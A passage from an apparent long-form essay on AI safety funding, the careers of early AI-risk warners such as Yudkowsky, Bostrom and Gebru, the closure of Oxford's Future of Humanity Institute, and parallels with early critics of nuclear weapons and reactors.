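The first two rows overlap. Manifund's estimates for all the funders in its main table, including some too small to appear here, add up to about $566 million for 2025. Coefficient Giving provided 72% of that, so a researcher it turned down had few other places to ask for a large sum.

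The public money in the table is small by comparison. AI Forge, a joint programme of the US government's defence research agency and its National Science Foundation, pays for work on understanding and controlling AI systems. Its call in the autumn of 2026 was open only to American universities, so MIRI and most of the other non-profits that had worked on AI risk for years could not have applied under their own names.

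### What the totals miss

Adding up every funder's figures counts some dollars twice. In 2025 Coefficient Giving awarded $25.6 million over three years to BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that has since become a funder. If BlueDot gives $20,000 of that to a programmer who wants to move into AI safety, the same $20,000 can appear in both organisations' totals. Manifund does not think such overlaps change the overall picture much.

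A long list of funders can also make support look more independent than it is. The Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, supply most of Coefficient Giving's money. In 2026 Moskovitz also provided $29 million of the $63 million in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round. Different people chose each funder's grants, but counting the two funders as separate donors would count Moskovitz twice.

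Other grants never appear in the public lists. In July 2026 Coefficient Giving committed up to $160 million to Resolution, a new non-profit that works on alignment. Observer called it the funder's biggest technical AI safety grant so far. Manifund could not find that grant in Coefficient's database, or one of more than $70 million to Redwood Research, another safety group. The database listed 189 grants in 2025 for Coefficient's main AI fund, but Coefficient's technical team alone said it had made at least 200. Some entries may combine several grants, but a total based on the database would still be too low.

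Announcements tend to make spending look higher than it is. The OpenAI Foundation aimed to invest $1 billion across all its programmes within a year, and it measures progress towards that goal by grant agreements approved, not cash paid. By late September 2026 it had approved more than $750 million in agreements and paid out nearly $200 million. Only part of this money is for AI safety. In June the foundation said it was finalising more than $130 million of grants for what it calls AI resilience, which includes protection against cyber-attacks and engineered diseases, but by November it had not named the recipients.

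Funders do not always give the money they promise. The Navigation Fund, cryptocurrency entrepreneur Jed McCaleb's foundation, said it would give $20 million a year to AI safety. Manifund found little sign that it had done so, and the statement is no longer on the fund's website. The Survival and Flourishing Fund withdrew a grant three days after announcing it, because of the recipient's public statements. He had already received a smaller grant.

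### The general foundations choose other worries

Most large American foundations with broad interests put little money into AI safety while the field was small. The Leverhulme Trust, a British funder of research in many subjects, was an early exception. In December 2015, the Oxford Martin School's *£10 million grant for research into impacts of machine intelligence* (2015) announced that the trust was giving that sum to a new centre in Cambridge. The grant was larger than the Future of Life Institute's entire first round. Bostrom's institute was one of the partners, but the centre belonged to established universities from the start.

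In July 2026 the Hewlett Foundation (2026) announced $100 million over five years for work on AI, biotechnology and quantum computing. It wants to protect power grids, hospitals and water systems from attacks that use AI, fix weaknesses in new technologies while there is time, and help governments write rules. The first exploratory grants went to institutions such as Stanford's Hoover Institution and Vanderbilt University. Hewlett had funded research on cyber policy for a decade, so it could treat AI as an extension of that work. Eli Sugarman, who leads the initiative, complained that too much of the debate "misses questions ordinary people care about most", meaning their safety and the effects on their families.

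Humanity AI (2026), a coalition of foundations including Ford, MacArthur and Mellon, is larger and has even less to do with extinction. It has promised $500 million over five years. In September it invited American non-profits to apply for $10 million in grants for projects on education, work, and the arts and humanities. It particularly wanted applicants who had never seen themselves as having a role in shaping AI. A group of teachers who want a say in which chatbots their school buys would fit the call much better than MIRI.

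These foundations were late to AI safety, but some wealthy donors had paid for work on AI's social harms much earlier. In 2017 the LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman gave $10 million to help launch a fund for research on bias and accountability in AI. The eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and several foundations also contributed, and Omidyar's philanthropic organisation is now a member of Humanity AI. The newer money therefore continues earlier funding for AI ethics more than it follows the AI safety funders.

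If their funding were spread evenly over five years, the two initiatives would provide $120 million a year, less than a third of what Coefficient Giving's two funds gave in 2025. Little of that money is likely to reach people who warned about extinction, but they have hardly lost it, because the foundations were never offering it for work on extinction risk.

### Shares in AI companies

The next large source of money may be the AI companies themselves. The OpenAI Foundation owns a large stake in OpenAI, so how much it can give depends on the company's value. Anthropic's seven co-founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, and a stock market listing would make it easier for them to turn shares into donations. Forbes estimates that each owns a little over 1.8% of the company, so at its February 2026 valuation of $380 billion the pledges would be worth about $38 billion. That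 is more than sixty times everything Manifund's funders gave in 2025. Other Anthropic employees have also promised to donate shares.

The founders' pledges are too uncertain to budget for yet. They are not legally binding, they don't commit the money to AI safety in particular, and share prices can fall a long way before anyone sells. In 2022, a large new fund backed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX encouraged people to leave their jobs to work on AI safety, but the money disappeared within months when the exchange collapsed. Some funders also worry about how money from AI companies might affect the work. Astralis, for example, refuses donations from the major AI companies and their employees.

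Amodei, who reviewed MIRI's papers for Open Philanthropy in 2016, is one of Anthropic's seven founders. His pledge alone would be worth over $5 billion at the February valuation, about ten thousand times the grant MIRI received after that review. But he gained much less from concern about AI risk than from the technology itself. His fortune comes from a company that sells AI, not from grants for work on AI risk, and investors might have valued a successful AI company just as highly if its founders had never worried about safety.

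### How much went to the organisations that came first?

In the 2015 grant round, at least 30% of the money went to organisations that were already working on AI risk before that year. This share is more informative than the recipients' ages, since a university like Oxford is centuries older than work on AI risk. No funder publishes a comparable breakdown for 2025 or 2026, but the known large grants suggest a much smaller share. Coefficient Giving's awards to Resolution, Redwood and BlueDot, plus $10 million for an institute that the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman is setting up, come to about $265 million, none of which went to an organisation that existed before 2015.

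Those four are not a fair sample, since funders like to publicise new ventures. Older groups connected with effective altruism still receive grants, and including them would raise the share. But the two best-known early organisations account for very little of the money. The Future of Humanity Institute closed in 2024, and ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc* lists MIRI's total revenue that year as $1.53 million, less than 2% of what Coefficient's technical programme and the Survival and Flourishing Fund together gave.

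Donations to a small organisation vary so much that a single year's figure can mislead. MIRI took in $25.6 million in 2021, according to Intellispect, which compiles tax filings. In 2024 it spent $6.51 million, about thirteen times what it spent around 2010, and was still drawing partly on its savings. MIRI's share of the field's money has shrunk because the field grew much faster than MIRI did.

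It also matters who is behind a new organisation. METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, took in $13.6 million in 2024, according to ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*. That was nearly nine times as much as MIRI. METR grew out of a research centre founded by Christiano, who had been thinking about these problems long before they were popular. In 2015 he received $50,000 from the Future of Life Institute, one of its smaller grants.

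Many other newcomers had no established reputation when they were funded, so it is hard to describe them as eminent latecomers being rewarded for other people's work. In 2019 Open Philanthropy gave $250,000 to a summer programme that some students were running as a side project. The programme, now called MATS, had five fellows in its first class and now takes about 100 people at a time. More than 80% of its former members work full-time in AI safety and security. By November 2026 BlueDot had made 1,276 grants for AI safety and biosecurity, averaging about $7,200.

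Some of the people who warned early about AI risk now help decide who gets funded. Lightcone Commons, a new joint fund whose donors include Tallinn and Moskovitz, relies on part-time evaluators to recommend grants. They include Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who was running MIRI when Open Philanthropy declined to give it a larger grant. The fund expects to give about $45 million in its first round, roughly ninety times the annual spending of Yudkowsky's institute when it shared its finances with GiveWell.

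## Who has gained standing in AI risk, and who has been passed over?

Yudkowsky now helps decide where tens of millions of dollars in grants should go, but he has never held a post in a university or a government. Some people who took up his concern after him run companies, direct research centres or advise governments. The table shows what standing eight people had when they began and what came later. Gebru, a computer scientist, worried about bias and other social harms, while the other seven worried about losing control of advanced AI.

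| Person | Took up the concern | Standing at the time | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | 2001–2002 | No degree or academic post | A large online readership; a bestselling book in 2025 |
| Nick Bostrom | By 2001 | Philosopher at the start of his career | Oxford professor and head of his own institute until 2024; a bestselling book in 2014 |
| Paul Christiano | Before 2015 | Graduate student | Researcher at OpenAI; founder of a research centre; head of safety at the US government's AI institute |
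| Dario Amodei | By 2016 | Researcher at Google | Research leader at OpenAI; chief executive of Anthropic |
| Stuart Russell | By 2014 | Professor and textbook author | Founder of a research centre at Berkeley |
| Yoshua Bengio | 2023 | Turing Award winner | Chair of the International AI Safety Report, which about 30 countries back |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 2023 | Turing Award winner | A worldwide audience; a Nobel Prize for earlier work |
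| Timnit Gebru | By 2018 | Recent PhD | Co-leader of Google's Ethical AI team until 2020; founder of an independent institute |

Hinton and Bengio already had the most standing, having won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, and they gained little formal rank by speaking out. Hinton left his job at Google to do so. His 2024 Nobel Prize rewarded work on neural networks that he had done decades before he began to fear them, so it should not count as a reward for the warning. Both men gained an audience. A Stanford student told the Anchorage Daily News in 2023 that he heard people discussing AI safety in the halls of the computer science building after Hinton left Google.

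Bengio's chairmanship is a clearer gain. Governments wanted someone to lead an assessment of AI risks, and they chose a scientist whom other scientists respected. Yudkowsky had been writing about those risks for more than twenty years but would have been a very unlikely choice. This is an example of the Matthew effect, although the governments also had a good reason to choose Bengio, who knew far more about how the systems worked.

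Amodei and Christiano gained more power over decisions than anyone else in the table, and neither was eminent when he started. Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy wrote in 2016 that working on AI risk brought little status or money. After a period at Bostrom's institute, Christiano helped create reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. The journalist Tom Ough notes in *The Anti-Catastrophe League* that every major language model now depends on this method. Christiano later became head of safety at what is now the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

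Many of today's leading safety researchers credit Yudkowsky's essays and Harry Potter fan fiction with drawing them into the field, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*. Until recently, academics were much more suspicious of him. Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of AI models at Harvard, compared their suspicion to how people feel towards someone "trying to recruit you to their religion".

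### Why did Oxford close the Future of Humanity Institute?

Bostrom had more conventional success than Yudkowsky, but then lost the institute he had built, Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. In 2015 he briefed a United Nations committee on the dangers of future technologies. In 2021 Boris Johnson, then the British prime minister, quoted the institute's philosopher Toby Ord in a speech to the UN General Assembly. According to the institute's closing statement, Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, which housed it, had already stopped it from hiring and raising money in 2020. In late 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the remaining contracts, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024.

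The staff blame bureaucracy. In the institute's final report, Anders Sandberg, one of the first researchers Bostrom hired, described a "gradual suffocation", the Oxford Times reported. An administrator had invented a joke unit of effort, the "Oxford", equal to reading and writing 308 emails, the number it had taken to get one small grant into the institute's account after both the donor and the university had approved it. Jan Kulveit ran a successful forecasting project during the first wave of COVID-19 and was offered money to extend it worldwide, but the university found the grant too complicated to accept and the extension never happened. Bostrom also complained of a "pressure to conform", according to Oxford's student newspaper Cherwell.

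Oxford has said very little about the closure. It told Ough that it regularly considers how best to organise its research, that it decided to close the institute after doing so, and that it recognised the institute's important contribution to an emerging field. Bostrom says the university told him it lacked the capacity to manage the institute.

Some former staff thought the institute was partly to blame for this. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, once a senior member, wrote that it "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". Owen Cotton-Barratt, who ran its programme for young researchers, resigned in 2021. In his resignation letter, he praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but said Bostrom delegated badly and had put his own research ahead of relations with the university. The letter reached the faculty, though not through Cotton-Barratt. The institute also asked Open Philanthropy,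 its largest donor, to press the vice-chancellor for more autonomy, a move that was poorly received.

In January 2023 Bostrom published and apologised for a 1996 email in which he had written that Black people were less intelligent than white people and had used a racial slur. The university suspended him, investigated, and concluded in August that he was not a racist and that his apology was sincere. The scandal cannot explain a freeze that began more than two years before it. In the online discussion *FHI has shut down yesterday*, someone Oxford had consulted about the institute's future said relations were "already highly dysfunctional" before the scandal. But the decision on contracts came only months after the investigation, and the affair is unlikely to have helped the institute. Bostrom says the university denied any connection.

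The faculty probably objected to the way the institute worked more than to its subject. Niel Bowerman, a former assistant director, told Ough that philosophers valued papers in prestigious journals, whereas the institute valued "cool ideas that could improve the world". The Global Priorities Institute, an Oxford centre with similar interests and more conventional academic habits, stayed open after the Future of Humanity Institute closed. Carla Cremer, a former research scholar at the Future of Humanity Institute, considers much of its research poor and possibly harmful.

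Within four months of the closure, Oxford announced a new AI laboratory in the same faculty, promising "big-picture thinking" but with none of the people who had brought the subject to the university. Most of them found other work in the field. Ord joined a research non-profit, Sandberg moved to an institute in Stockholm, and dozens of former staff work for AI companies, think tanks and governments. Bostrom, who told Ough that the closure had come as a relief, became principal researcher at the new Macrostrategy Research Initiative.

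### The training pipeline

By 2023 a student could start a career in AI safety without first joining an obscure mailing list. The Anchorage Daily News reported that Open Philanthropy had spent nearly half a billion dollars to develop talent for the field. Open Philanthropy's university fellowship paid undergraduate leaders of campus groups up to $80,000 a year, about what Yudkowsky had earned in 2011 after a decade of work. The groups, which had appeared on about 20 campuses in the United States and Europe, could also claim up to $100,000 a year in expenses.

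Gabriel Mukobi, who founded the group at Stanford, had been campaigning against animal farming. At first he found it hard to believe that AI could wipe out humanity, but he changed his mind as he watched the technology improve in 2022. He was a newcomer with almost no reputation, but he still considered the subject risky for a person's reputation. Under his plan, the group would concentrate on students and avoid approaching AI professors who did not share its views.

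The fellowships that follow are now much harder to enter. Transformer reported that applications to the MATS training programme had grown about twentyfold in three years and that its admission rate was close to Harvard's. With so many applicants, selectors can favour people who already have good degrees and publications, so the programme may be less open to unknowns than when it started. MATS's figure for former members who work in the field excludes the applicants it rejected.

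Shazeda Ahmed and her colleagues examined how this community holds together. They looked at web forums, careers advice, forecasts about AI, safety research papers and prize competitions, according to a summary by CITP, Princeton's technology policy centre. They argue that believers in effective altruism, long-term thinking and existential risk have merged into one "epistemic community", a group that shares moral convictions and ways of deciding what counts as knowledge. A student might meet the community's ideas in a reading group, get careers advice from people who accept them, win a prize those people judge, and then carry the same assumptions into a company or a ministry.

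Ahmed and her colleagues described one community and did not examine AI ethics researchers in the same way, so their study cannot show that AI safety is more closed than neighbouring fields. Ahmed had previously worked at the AI Now Institute, which studies AI's social effects, and she has become a firm critic of AI safety. According to the notes to a later podcast, *AI Safety’s Spiral of Urgency w/ Shazeda Ahmed*, she explains that the field props itself up by continually reproducing its own urgency.

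People closer to the field have noticed some of the same habits. Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, describes funders, researchers and company staff who live together, marry and hire one another. Christiano is married to a senior AI adviser at Coefficient. Alex Altair, an independent researcher, said it is much easier to take on someone he already knows than to vet a stranger. The AI Alignment Forum, where researchers discuss their work, admits people who have earned the trust of existing members, and its moderators say that doing alignment research for a living is not enough to get in.

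These habits save time, which matters to people who expect dangerous AI within a few years, but they can also deprive outsiders of credit. Language-processing researchers complained to Transformer that newcomers trained in AI safety ignore mainstream academic venues and so "rediscover" methods that others have already published.

### How separate are safety and ethics researchers?

Whether the AI safety field has passed over ethics researchers depends partly on whether they belong to it. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) consider the simple view that any project aimed at preventing or reducing harm from AI counts as AI safety. They argue that many safety researchers and organisations do not talk as if they accept this view. If it is right, Gebru's work on biased software is AI safety, and the field's main donors largely ignored one of its own researchers who gave early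 warnings. On a narrower view, she belongs to a neighbouring field with its own conferences and donors. Sociologists use the term "boundary work" for attempts to decide which people and ideas count as part of a field. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) point out in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* that the outcome can affect who gets a grant.

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured the separation between the two fields by looking at who writes papers together. They started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, and used keywords and then a language model to pick out 6,442 on safety or ethics. They labelled a paper pure safety or pure ethics if it matched only that field's keywords, and mixed otherwise. They classified authors in the same way, by adding up their papers, and then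 mapped co-authorship among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers.

The study's main result is that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one camp, either safety or ethics. It also reports that contact between the camps depends on very few people. The best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest co-author chains linking each safety researcher to each ethics researcher.

The second finding is weaker than it sounds. Roytburg and Miller also shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random among the same authors, and the top 1% still lay on 52.9% of the chains. So most of the dependence on a few people comes from the shape of the network, in which some authors have a great many collaborators. A better sign of a real divide is that only 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs were connected within five steps, compared with 21.5% when the labels were shuffled. That gap is statistically solid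 but modest.

The classification also hides overlap between safety and ethics. Among authors with at least two papers, 51% had a mixed record, 27% were purely safety and 22% were purely ethics. A mixed record may mean little, since a single stray keyword could produce one, but it is hard to describe the field as two entirely separate camps when half of the regular authors fall into neither. The study also leaves out preprints and forum posts, where much of the safety community's work appears, so it may miss the most isolated people.

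Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared the titles and abstracts of 3,550 AI ethics and safety papers. Ethics papers dealt more with injustice and harms that had already happened, and safety papers more with the dangers of future capabilities. Both raised concerns about opaque systems, results that others cannot reproduce, and weak governance. Some of the distance between the two groups may come from training more than from beliefs about extinction. Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 researchers from both fields for *Studying People to Study AI* and found that those with technical specialities tended to collaborate less with other disciplines.

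### Did extinction take attention away from present harms?

Gebru had solid evidence of harm from AI before most people had heard of language models. In 2018 she and Joy Buolamwini showed that commercial face-analysis software misclassified dark-skinned women far more often than light-skinned men. In 2020 she co-wrote a paper on the dangers of large language models, including the prejudices they absorb from text on the internet. Google objected to the paper, and she lost her job there in the dispute that followed. She says the company fired her, and Google says she resigned. She had warned about language models before Hinton, who also worked at Google, became alarmed by them.

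Three years later Gebru told the Anchorage Daily News that "the conversation is just hijacked". She and other ethics researchers said that talk of rogue AI was drowning out calls to deal with racist mortgage algorithms and with companies that train models on artists' work without paying them. The academic paper *AI and the falling sky* makes a similar argument and adds that technology company leaders have a conflict of interest when they lead public debate about ethics. By talking about machines that might kill everyone in twenty years, executives can avoid discussing the ones that refuse people loans now. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk* argues that work on present problems would also make the worst outcomes less likely, since a crude, faulty AI connected to nuclear weapons could kill millions without being superintelligent.

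Mike Levine of Open Philanthropy replied that algorithmic racism deserved a robust response, but that few other donors were paying for work on risks that sounded speculative. Grunewald (2023), in *Attention on AI X-Risk Likely Hasn't Distracted from Current Harms from AI*, questioned the assumption that concern about extinction must take attention from AI's current harms. Attention is limited, but an article about extinction might displace one unrelated to AI, or make readers more curious about AI's other harms.

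Ethics also had a strong position in AI policy before the extinction debate reached governments. National AI strategies already had long sections on it, and UNESCO adopted a recommendation on AI ethics in 2021. The recommendation gives detailed guidance on fairness but, as Roytburg and Miller note, does not engage with long-term catastrophe. They also complain that the International AI Safety Report largely neglects bias and fairness, although its first edition had a section on bias.

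The argument that concern about extinction has displaced concern about bias is weakest for money. Open Philanthropy's donors chose AI safety because of their beliefs about extinction, and there is little reason to think they would otherwise have paid for audits of mortgage software. The argument is stronger for the time of ministers and officials. The two-day summit at Bletchley Park could cover only so many subjects, and it concentrated on the most advanced models. When Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute in 2025, it said that the institute would not focus on bias. But by then the government was emphasising security and economic growth, so the change was not simply a victory for people worried about extinction.

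### Does the complaint about latecomers fit?

The complaint that latecomers who already had standing get most of the gains fits Bengio's appointment and Oxford's new laboratory fairly well, but fits the founders of AI companies poorly. Shane Legg was arguing with Yudkowsky about safety two years before co-founding DeepMind, and Amodei was writing about accidents in AI systems in 2016. Both took up the concern early and got their power from building AI.

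Yudkowsky is also still recognized. In 2025 he and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which became a New York Times bestseller. Transformer traces modern alignment research back to his work, and Roytburg and Miller write that AI safety began with two philosophers, Yudkowsky and Bostrom. He and Soares have a say over other people's grants, but he has no such say over the companies, which continue to do what he and Soares ask governments to stop.

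Bostrom's influence may also have partly undermined his warning. Before he co-founded OpenAI, Sam Altman called *Superintelligence* the best thing he had seen on AI risk. Ough raises the possibility that Altman and other chief executives would have been less aware of how powerful superintelligent machines could be if Bostrom had described them less vividly.

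## What happened to the people who first warned about nuclear weapons and reactors?

The physicist Leo Szilard helped start the American atomic bomb project and later tried to stop the United States from dropping its first bombs on cities. In 1939 he drafted the letter in which Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb. By June 1945 Germany had surrendered without building one. Szilard was then in Chicago, among scientists who had finished most of their work on the project and had time to think about what would come next.

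Franck, Hughes and five colleagues wrote to the US government in *The Franck Report* (1945), arguing that secrecy would protect the United States for only a few years because physicists everywhere knew the basic science. They guessed that other countries would need three or four years to overcome the American lead. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima. They proposed first demonstrating the bomb to United Nations representatives in a desert or on a barren island. They thought a country that dropped it on a city without warning would struggle to persuade others to accept international control.

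These early warnings came from eminent scientists. James Franck, who chaired the group, had a Nobel Prize, and Glenn Seaborg had helped to discover plutonium. According to the Nuclear Museum, it is uncertain whether the secretary of war, Henry Stimson, ever saw their report. The committee advising him had already recommended using the bomb without warning, and its scientific panel, which included Robert Oppenheimer, soon reported that it saw no acceptable alternative. Eugene Rabinowitch, who drafted the Chicago report, remembered "a kind of soundproof wall" between the scientists and Washington. A military censor later inked out a sentence of the report.

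### What the atomic scientists won

Once the bombing of Hiroshima had made the atomic bomb public, the scientists could campaign openly. In December 1945 Rabinowitch and a colleague started the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, which is still published. Wellerstein (2012), in *The Uncensored Franck Report (1945-1946)*, considers the Chicago report part of the magazine's prehistory. Scientists from the bomb laboratories also formed what became the Federation of American Scientists. They lobbied against a bill that would have let military officers run atomic energy, and in 1946 Congress created a civilian Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) instead.

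It was a real but narrow victory. The historian J. Samuel Walker points out that the 1946 act gave the new agency, the AEC, the main jobs of producing bomb material and developing weapons. The civilians who ran it were therefore in charge of weapons production. *Containing the Atom* (Walker 1992) records that the agency's contractors employed about 135,000 people by 1952. International control, the aim the Chicago group cared about most, failed when the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on terms.

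In 1954, after a closed hearing, the AEC voted four to one to take away Robert Oppenheimer's security clearance. Oppenheimer had not opposed the bombing of Japan, but in 1949, as chairman of the AEC's main advisory committee, he advised against a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, and he made powerful enemies. The AEC cited his character and his friendships with communists, and he had lied to security officers during the war. The hearing also discussed his opposition to the hydrogen bomb at length. He kept his post as director of the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, but without a clearance he could no longer advise the government on weapons.

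Robert Oppenheimer's rehabilitation came in stages. In 1963 the Atomic Energy Commission, now chaired by Glenn Seaborg, gave him its Enrico Fermi Award and $50,000, but it did not restore his say over weapons policy. In December 2022, 55 years after he died, the secretary of energy cancelled the 1954 decision to revoke his security clearance because the commission had broken its own rules. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who left the bomb project in 1944 and spent the rest of his life campaigning against nuclear weapons, did not receive the Nobel Peace Prize until 1995.

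### Gofman and Tamplin

A 1954 law had made the AEC responsible for both promoting and regulating nuclear power. In 1963 the agency's Livermore laboratory in California hired John Gofman, a physician and chemist, to study how radiation affects people. Seaborg had supervised Gofman's doctorate and considered him one of his most brilliant students. Arthur Tamplin, a former student of Gofman's, led a group under him.

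In October 1968 the physicist Ernest Sternglass announced that fallout from bomb tests had killed 375,000 American infants. Tamplin checked the claim and estimated that the number was 4,000 at most. The AEC liked his rebuttal but objected to his estimate, and an official asked him to remove it and submit it separately to a technical journal. He refused, and the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* published his full argument, including the estimate.

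In October 1969 Gofman and Tamplin turned to the legal limit on radiation from nuclear plants. Official guidance let the average member of the public receive 0.17 rads (a unit of absorbed radiation) a year, or about 5 rads over thirty years. From studies of heavily exposed people, they assumed that each rad raised a person's chance of cancer by 1%, so 5 rads would raise it by 5%. About 280 in every 100,000 Americans got cancer each year, so a 5% increase meant 14 more. Among some 100 million people over thirty, that came to 14,000 extra cases a year. An allowance for young children brought the total to 16,000, according to Calabrese's reconstruction in *The Gofman-Tamplin Cancer Risk Controversy*, or 17,000, according to Walker. They later decided that radiation was twice as dangerous as they had assumed and raised the figure to 32,000. They first asked for the limit to be cut to a tenth,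 and later for no releases at all.

The AEC's scientists objected that small doses spread over years probably do less harm than the same amount received at once, and that the whole country could not receive the maximum permitted dose, because that limit applied at a plant's fence. One commissioner, Theos Thompson, calculated that all the plants then running, under construction or planned would cause less than one extra cancer a year.

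The argument soon turned nasty. The commissioners decided not to restrict what the two men said in public, and Seaborg opposed firing them, but a Livermore manager made Tamplin rewrite a conference paper. Gofman told an audience that AEC officials had "not a shred of honesty" among them. In July 1970 the *Washington Post* reported that Tamplin had lost eleven of his twelve staff. Livermore blamed budget cuts and said that seven of the eleven had moved by mutual agreement. Walker concludes that the cut was "retaliatory in intent and effect". He had little reason to take Gofman and Tamplin's side, since he was the official historian of the agency that took over the AEC's regulatory work and thought the two men had alarmed the public needlessly.

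According to The Nation's *John Gofman's Nuclear Courage*, the AEC then threatened to withdraw $250,000 for Gofman's cancer research, the National Cancer Institute refused to replace it, and he resigned and returned to the University of California at Berkeley. He retired early and spent decades opposing nuclear power. Tamplin moved to an environmental group.

Some opponents of nuclear power called Gofman the father of their movement. He told Mother Earth News that the title belonged to others, particularly Larry Bogart, who had been campaigning long before him. Gofman attributed the label to the data he and Tamplin had supplied, though their credentials and their jobs inside the AEC must also have helped.

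The standards also became stricter. Forrest Western, who worked on radiation standards at the AEC, had proposed tightening them in July 1968, more than a year before Gofman and Tamplin spoke out. Early in 1970 the commissioners agreed to new numerical limits, but dropped them when a leading congressman threatened to stop supporting the agency. In June 1971 they went ahead over his objections, with targets for new plants that in effect cut public exposure to a hundredth of the old limit. Gofman and Tamplin had originally asked for a cut to a tenth. Walker thinks the two men helped push the commissioners to act. Western got almost no credit for his earlier proposal, and Walker thinks the AEC got less than it deserved.

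### Were their numbers right?

Calabrese, a toxicologist who rejects the assumption that harm is proportional to dose even at the lowest doses, says expert estimates a decade later were about a tenth of theirs. Other figures do not support so large a gap. In 1972 a National Academy of Sciences committee, which the government had requested because of the controversy, estimated how many deaths exposure at the full limit would cause. Reason's *The Magical Malignancy Multiplying Machine*, which is scathing about Gofman, quotes a risk per unit of dose from the academy's 1980 report and one that Gofman was using by then. EPA (2011), a US Environmental Protection Agency review, gives a newer figure. The last three rows of the table apply those three risks to 200 million people receiving 0.17 rads a year.

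| Estimate | Extra cancers a year | Extra cancer deaths a year |
|---|---|---|
| Gofman and Tamplin, 1969 | 16,000–17,000 | not given |
| Gofman and Tamplin, 1970 | 32,000 | not given |
| National Academy of Sciences, 1972 | not given | about 6,000 (range 3,000–15,000) |
| National Academy of Sciences, 1980 | not given | 7,000–17,000 |
| Gofman, early 1980s | not given | 127,000 |
| EPA, 2011 | 39,000 | 20,000 |

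The first two estimates were not exaggerated, judging by the 2011 figures. The comparison is rough because Gofman and Tamplin counted only the doses people receive before age thirty, and because doctors now diagnose more cancers. The EPA's uncertainty range is about 19,000 to 71,000 cases, and its method relies on the assumption that Calabrese disputes. Gofman's later figure is much too high by any official estimate.

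Nobody ever received the doses in Gofman and Tamplin's calculation. They were roughly right about the harm the rules permitted, but Thompson was probably much closer on the harm the plants would cause. A newspaper reader who heard "32,000 cancers" would have had trouble telling which of these the figure described. The dispute over small doses continues. President Trump has ordered a rewrite of the radiation rules, and *Nuclear Power Reforms* reports that it is expected to drop the principle of keeping exposure as low as reasonably achievable.

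### The emergency cooling hearings

A reactor's fuel keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops. If a large pipe breaks and the cooling water escapes, emergency pumps have to flood the core before the fuel melts. In small-scale tests around 1970, much of the emergency water never reached the core. The Atomic Energy Commission responded in June 1971 with interim rules and kept licensing plants.

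Daniel Ford, a young economist at Harvard, had seen an Atomic Energy Commission notice inviting the public to request a hearing on a reactor in Massachusetts. According to *Challenging the Atomic Energy Commission*, he wrote to the Boston newspapers, and the *Globe* ran a short item that left out the deadline. After several phone calls, it printed his letter a few days before the deadline. A reporter also put him in touch with a physicist from the Union of Concerned Scientists, which had started at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 1969 and had very few active members. Henry Kendall, an MIT physicist, recalled in the American Institute of Physics oral history *Henry Kendall* that by early 1972 the group was "really just two of us", himself and Ford.

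Ford and Kendall would write a technical study, hold a press conference and then testify. In January 1972 the AEC opened national hearings on the reactor cooling rules, probably hoping to settle the matter quickly, but the hearings lasted until July 1973. Under questioning, engineers from the AEC's own staff and laboratories admitted that they shared many of the doubts. This helped Ford and Kendall more than any study of their own could have, because the agency could not easily dismiss its own experts as cranks. Much of the original worry therefore came from people inside the AEC, whose names few people now remember.

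In December 1973 the AEC issued stricter rules, which among other things lowered the maximum temperature allowed for the metal around the fuel from 2,300 to 2,200 degrees Fahrenheit. The Federation of American Scientists (1975) printed a statement that many, if not most, reactor designers found the new rules excessively conservative. By then Congress had abolished the AEC and given its regulatory work to a separate Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The hearings had damaged the AEC's reputation, though its double role had many other critics.

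The Union of Concerned Scientists grew quickly. More than 2,000 scientists and engineers signed its 1975 declaration calling for far fewer new reactors, according to Witkin's *Three Harvard Scientists Lead Call to Stop Nuclear Reactors*. Kendall stayed at MIT and shared the 1990 Nobel Prize in Physics for earlier work on quarks.

### Who got the jobs after Three Mile Island?

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost cooling water through a stuck valve, and part of its core melted. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission calls the accident a turning point that led it to pay more attention to severe accidents and human error. Most of the positions created after the accident went to people who were already established in government, industry or the navy.

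President Carter's commission on the Three Mile Island accident had twelve members and was chaired by the mathematician John Kemeny, president of Dartmouth College. They included a state governor, a professor of nuclear engineering and a woman who lived near the plant. Gofman, Tamplin, Kendall and Ford were not members, but Theodore Taylor was. He was a former bomb designer who had spent years warning the public about a different danger, that terrorists could steal nuclear material. The power companies set up their own body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, to inspect one another's plants. Its first head was Eugene Wilkinson, a retired admiral who had commanded the first nuclear submarine. He recruited many navy veterans, who had run reactors under the strict discipline the companies needed to learn.

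Before the accident at Three Mile Island, Carlyle Michelson, an engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, had written that a small leak could mislead operators into thinking a reactor had plenty of water. The operators at Three Mile Island made that mistake and turned down the emergency cooling. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission rewarded Michelson's warning by putting him in charge of a new office that studied mishaps at working plants. Because he had raised the problem through technical channels rather than at press conferences, the commission could appoint him without endorsing one of its public critics.

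### Foundations arrive and leave

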